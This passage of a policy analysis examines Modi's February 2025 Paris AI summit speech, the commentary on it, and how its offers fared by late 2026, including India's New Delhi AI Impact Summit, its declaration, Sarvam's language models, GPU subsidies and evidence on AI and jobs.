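It also depends on how much the signatories of a statement can decide without the United States. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute summed up Vance's message to the Europeans as "you're actually not the ones who are making the calls", according to Unique Tokens. The same message would apply to India, which had no leading AI company either. The future of the summits was also uncertain. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reported that some European officials were considering asking for an end to them because this one had produced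 so little.

*PM Modi at AI Summit 2025*, a comment from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, goes further than Ray. It credits the speech with highlighting "India's emerging leadership in AI" and setting out the country's AI roadmap and investments. Its best evidence is the agreements that accompanied Modi's visit, which are more concrete than anything in the address. They include an India-France declaration on AI, a planned joint centre for digital sciences and support for Indian start-ups at Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris.

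The comment is less reliable as an account of the speech. It describes India's pool of AI talent as the largest in the world, while Modi called it one of the largest. He didn't discuss manufacturing or give any investment figures. The comment also concludes that India sees AI as a way to strengthen its defence, which may well be true but isn't in the speech. It cites the joint statement that the two governments issued the next day, and may have blended it with the speech.

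Sinha was much less impressed, calling the address "extremely generic" and "mundane". That is a fair description of much of it. Almost any head of government could have said that the world should build trust, address deepfakes and use AI for the global good, and no listener would have had to change a policy in response. Sinha still found some clues to how India might run the next summit. The line about access for the Global South matched India's message during its G20 presidency, and Modi's praise for digital public infrastructure suggested that India would again use an international gathering to show off its national projects.

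That approach seems more useful than treating the speech as a statement of doctrine, though "generic" is too dismissive of the passage on access. Sinha also called open-source AI a key theme of the address, as Business Standard's headline implied, but Modi gave it only one sentence.

Sinha's sharper criticism is that the summit's turn from safety to innovation suited an Indian state with a "lackadaisical approach" to governing AI, even in healthcare and facial recognition. As host, the government could steer discussion towards investment and access while avoiding scrutiny of its weak legal protections. Modi's speech partly supports this. He said governance was "not just about managing risks and rivalries". The dangers he listed, such as disinformation and deepfakes, come mostly from private misuse and foreign interference, and he didn't mention surveillance, policing or individual rights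 against the state.

Other passages fit Sinha's reading less well. Modi opened by describing a flaw in AI, asked for common standards and wanted governments to address risks. Sinha also expected Indian policymakers to be comfortable with talk of national sovereignty, but Modi never used the word "sovereignty". The charge that India wanted to avoid scrutiny rests on its domestic record. A government with good laws might have given the same speech, because many poor countries need access to AI more urgently than new rules for it.

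Safety advocates agreed that the summit had changed direction. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity", partly because leaders had not prepared for AI's security threats. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was too vague. Neither singled out India in these reports, so their complaints support Sinha's account of the shift but not of India's motives.

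CSIS went too far in suggesting that AI safety had disappeared from the official documents. The signatories of the summit statement asked for AI to be "safe", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. Modi's speech had less on safety than the statement, which his government signed.

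## What became of the speech's claims and offers by December 2026

Hosting the next summit was the offer from Modi's Paris speech that India most clearly fulfilled. Officials had first spoken of a date later in 2025, but the AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026 and ran until 21 February, a day longer than planned. It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government.

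The Indian government built the programme around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups on subjects ranging from workers' skills to energy-efficient AI. The organisers wanted to talk less about the most capable models and more about getting existing AI into farming, hospitals, schools and public offices. They also let the general public in for the first time. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* quotes Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, who praised this and also pointed out that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

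### The New Delhi declaration

The final text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports gave lower figures because governments kept joining. There were 88 endorsers when the summit closed and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

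The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran all endorsed the declaration. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. The absence of Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan is a noticeable gap in a text meant to represent the Global South.

The declaration's wording suggests that the US government could endorse it without changing its position. This is a simpler explanation than the one Singh and colleagues give, which credits India with balancing different approaches to AI, though they may be right. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages, and the signatories promise to respect national sovereignty. The word "multilateral" doesn't appear, and an official at the Paris talks had said that language about multilateralism put the Americans off. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*,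 reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, used his speech in Delhi to reject centralised oversight of AI.

The declaration also avoids the word "safety". By Singh and colleagues' count, the word appeared 15 times in the Bletchley declaration, 14 times in the Seoul one and six times in the Paris statement. The Delhi signatories wrote about "secure and trusted" AI instead, although the working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI". India was following a trend that Britain and the United States, two founders of the summit series, had helped to set when they dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025.

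Lokendra Sharma of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school, was kinder. In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, Sharma (2026) conceded that getting so many parties to agree had made the text broad and generic, but welcomed its support for open-source AI and for spreading AI widely. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* called the language a retreat from "even modest collective ambition". Both descriptions fit, because India got rivals to sign the same text by asking very little of them.

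### Access for poorer countries

In Paris, Modi said that the Global South lacked computing power, talent, data and money. The Delhi summit produced several initiatives on access, but none requires anyone to supply any of the four.

The most prominent is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it. In the declaration, the much larger group of signatories "take note" of it, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without adopting it. They also take note of a Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying AI projects that have worked elsewhere.

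The Trusted AI Commons, the most practical of the new schemes, is a planned shared library of tools for testing AI systems, including benchmarks, auditing methods and ways to reduce bias. According to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from CPPR, a research centre in Kochi, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it by the end of February. The countries included Brazil, France, Nigeria and Britain but not the United States. A government such as Tanzania's could use the library to check whether a system it was about to buy treated people fairly. India is to host the small secretariat. The scheme is the closest match to Modi's offer in Paris to share India's "experience and expertise", because it has a named host and a defined job. It does not require audits of systems already in use.

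The declaration's main omission on access is the concentration of computing power. Nolan noted that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that the signatories avoided the subject. The large sums came from companies such as Microsoft, which said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. That would bring data centres to some poorer countries but leave an American company in charge of them. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, see a continuing pattern in which Global South countries offer their resources, land and populations to help others' AI grow.

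Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, also made two voluntary commitments: to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in neglected languages and cultural settings. The second commitment addresses the kind of failure Modi had illustrated with the left-handed writer. It will be hard to tell whether the companies keep their word. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the summit series has no secretariat and that nobody tracks progress from one meeting to the next. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

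### The prediction about rights

In March 2025, Sinha had predicted that India would use its summit to talk about innovation, investment and access while avoiding scrutiny of its rights record. The official outcome matched this prediction almost completely. The declaration doesn't mention human rights, which were among the concerns in the Paris statement. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Pledges by two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, come to $210 billion on their own, but Reliance plans to spend its share over seven years and Adani by 2035.

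The programme leaned the same way. Before the summit began, Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed its 793 public events. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), he found that government bodies were helping to organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries. Gupta is a critic of the government and his keyword search was rough, since a session can deal with discrimination without naming it in the title. But company executives had their own round table at the summit, and neither trade unions nor human rights groups had anything comparable.

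The organisers accredited civil society sessions as part of the main programme, and Hickok and colleagues helped run a side event for more than 400 people. But civil society groups could not attend on the day Modi spoke to the assembled leaders.

The policing of the summit showed what worried the critics. Cameras there compared faces with police databases that included repeat protesters, and sent alerts to officers, some of whom wore AI-enabled smart glasses. More than 20,000 police and other personnel relied on the system, according to Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026).

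Sinha's prediction was less accurate about outside scrutiny. Five days before the summit opened, the Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published a report on AI-enabled surveillance and hate speech in India. When the summit ended, Amnesty International accused world leaders in *Global/India* (2026) of praising India's technology while its human rights problems were "papered over". Hosting brought the Indian government more criticism on this subject than the Paris summit had.

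It would also be unfair to blame India alone for the declaration's lack of language on rights. A text that China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia were all willing to endorse was never likely to include much on the subject, whoever drafted it.

### An Indian language model

Modi told the Paris audience that India was building its own large language model. A year later, India had several. The IndiaAI Mission had chosen 12 organisations to develop models, and the best-documented results come from one of them, the start-up Sarvam AI. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, puts public support for Sarvam at 246.72 crore rupees (about $27 million) in money and computing time.

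Sarvam unveiled two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the Delhi summit and released them for download in March 2026. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on processors supplied by the IndiaAI Mission. It devoted a substantial part of the training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. The software that splits text into pieces for the models handles all 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution, in 12 scripts, so that users of Odia or Santali don't pay several times more than English users for the same sentence. The government-backed BharatGen project launched a 17-billion-parameter model for 22 languages at the same summit.

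By the spring of 2026 India had a competent model of its own, though not one at the frontier. On Sarvam's own tests, the larger model did about as well as other open models of its size. It answered 78.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 80.1% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. At repairing real software it scored 45%, well behind the 57.6% of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of almost the same size. In Indian languages it won about 90% of head-to-head comparisons judged by Google's Gemini 3. Sarvam designed that last test by translating 110 English prompts, so it measures the ability to answer questions in Indian languages more than knowledge of Indian life. The larger models that Sarvam chose for comparison, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, were already a generation old.

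The models only partly meet Modi's call for openness. Sarvam calls them open-source and published them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. People can download the weights but not the training data, which the company describes as "curated in-house". CIOL's *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India* uses "open weight", which is more accurate than "open-source".

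### Computing power

Modi had also said that India gave start-ups and researchers affordable computing power. By February 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, according to CPPR. The Indian government put the subsidised price in 2025 at about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour per GPU. Commercial providers commonly charged two dollars or more an hour for a top chip, so the claim about affordability was sound. However, the number of GPUs doesn't show how easily a small company can get time on them, which matters more to the start-ups and researchers Modi had in mind.

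At the summit the government set a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. It also announced that it would add more than 20,000, bringing the total to about 58,000. Meeting the target would therefore require about another 42,000 within ten months.

During the summit, India also tied its chip supply more closely to the United States by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure semiconductor production and counter China. Modi had talked in Paris of pooling resources across borders, which Pax Silica does, but only among chosen partners.

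### The bodies Modi backed in Paris

Modi's closing remarks in Paris covered an AI foundation (apparently Current AI), a council for sustainable AI, and GPAI. ORF America, a Washington think tank, reported that Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The coalition on sustainable AI was still active in June 2025, when it publicised India's public consultation on the Delhi summit.

None of the three bodies appears in the Delhi declaration, and Modi didn't mention them in his opening address at the summit. The declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives" and then lists new ones. Digital Watch warned of duplication in a crowded field and of poor follow-through from earlier summits. The omission doesn't prove that India had lost interest, because officials can support a fund or a partnership without publicizing it. But India could have used the summit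 and the declaration to argue for a global GPAI before 90 governments, and it used them to promote its own platforms instead.

The idea behind the sustainability coalition lasted better than its name. Modi had argued in Paris for models that need less data and energy, and the Delhi signatories stressed the importance of energy-efficient systems and recognised a set of voluntary principles for them.

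### Jobs

Modi's claim that work "does not disappear due to technology" is the hardest to check, because a year or two of data can't settle a question about decades. The research published in 2025 partly supports it.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024, though some workers had taken on new tasks because of AI. This is close to what Modi predicted.

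Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. They reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older colleagues in the same occupations kept their jobs. Other causes are possible, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies had stopped hiring beginners for tasks that AI can do. The work still existed, but it had become harder for beginners to get into, and retraining is of limited help to people who have never been hired.

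This matters a great deal in India, where technology-services companies hire many graduates to write and maintain software for foreign clients. The largest, Tata Consultancy Services, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2% of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch, not AI. In October 2025 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, warned that employment across the industry could fall from 7.5 to 8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031 if nothing changed, but estimated that AI might create up to 4 million new jobs if the country acted quickly.

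These are scenarios, and the higher figure comes from a body that was arguing for a new national programme. Even so, the government's own advisers had made Modi's prediction conditional. They said new work would appear if India trained people in time, and about two million jobs would be lost if it did not.

All of this evidence also predates the models people now use. The Danish result, for example, is about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Sharma wrote in February 2026 of "astounding leaps" over the previous few weeks in AI's ability to do entry-level work, including legal research and complex programming.

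The Delhi summit responded mainly with advice. The International Labour Organization helped write a playbook on protecting workers' rights as industries adopt AI, and 24 countries endorsed voluntary principles on training and retraining. The companies promised to publish data on how people use their systems. If they do, the data could prove more useful than the advice, because it would show which tasks AI is taking over before the effects appear in employment statistics.

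### How Modi's own position moved

Modi addressed the leaders in Delhi on 19 February 2026. Much of the official text, PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), is similar to the Paris speech. He again called for AI to be democratised, especially for the Global South, warned about deepfakes and asked for global standards. He also said again that people should stay in charge, comparing AI to a satellite navigation system that suggests a route while the driver decides.

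Modi became more optimistic about jobs. In Paris he had called job losses AI's "most feared disruption". In Delhi he left that out and compared AI to the internet, which had created jobs that nobody foresaw. He predicted that more people would find creative and "higher-value" roles, but also said that the future of work was "not pre-defined" and would depend on people's decisions. This last point improves on his appeal to history in Paris because it allows for the possibility that things could go badly.

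He also argued more sharply for openness. He criticised unnamed countries and companies that treat AI as a "strategic asset" to be developed in secret, and argued that millions of young people could make shared code safer. In the same week, India joined Pax Silica, an alliance founded on the idea that AI hardware is a strategic asset.

The main new element was a set of five principles that he called MANAV, the Hindi word for "human". The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. Sovereignty, a word he had not used in Paris, means that data belongs to the people who generate it. Accountable governance means "transparent rules and robust oversight". His government had not asked anyone for that much in the declaration.

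Two of his proposals were more specific. He said AI should be "child-safe and family-guided", a subject missing from the Paris speech. He also said digital content should carry labels showing whether AI had made it, much as food carries nutrition labels. In an article published after the summit, narendramodi.in's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, he wrote that India already required such labels by law for synthetic content. In Paris he had named deepfakes as a problem but had not suggested a remedy.

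In his Delhi address, Modi did not mention bias, which he had opened with in Paris, or AI's need for green power. He also no longer described India as a country with experience to share. Instead, he invited companies to "Design and Develop in India" and told them that any model that succeeded there could work anywhere. He said that some see fear in AI and others see fortune, and that India sees fortune.
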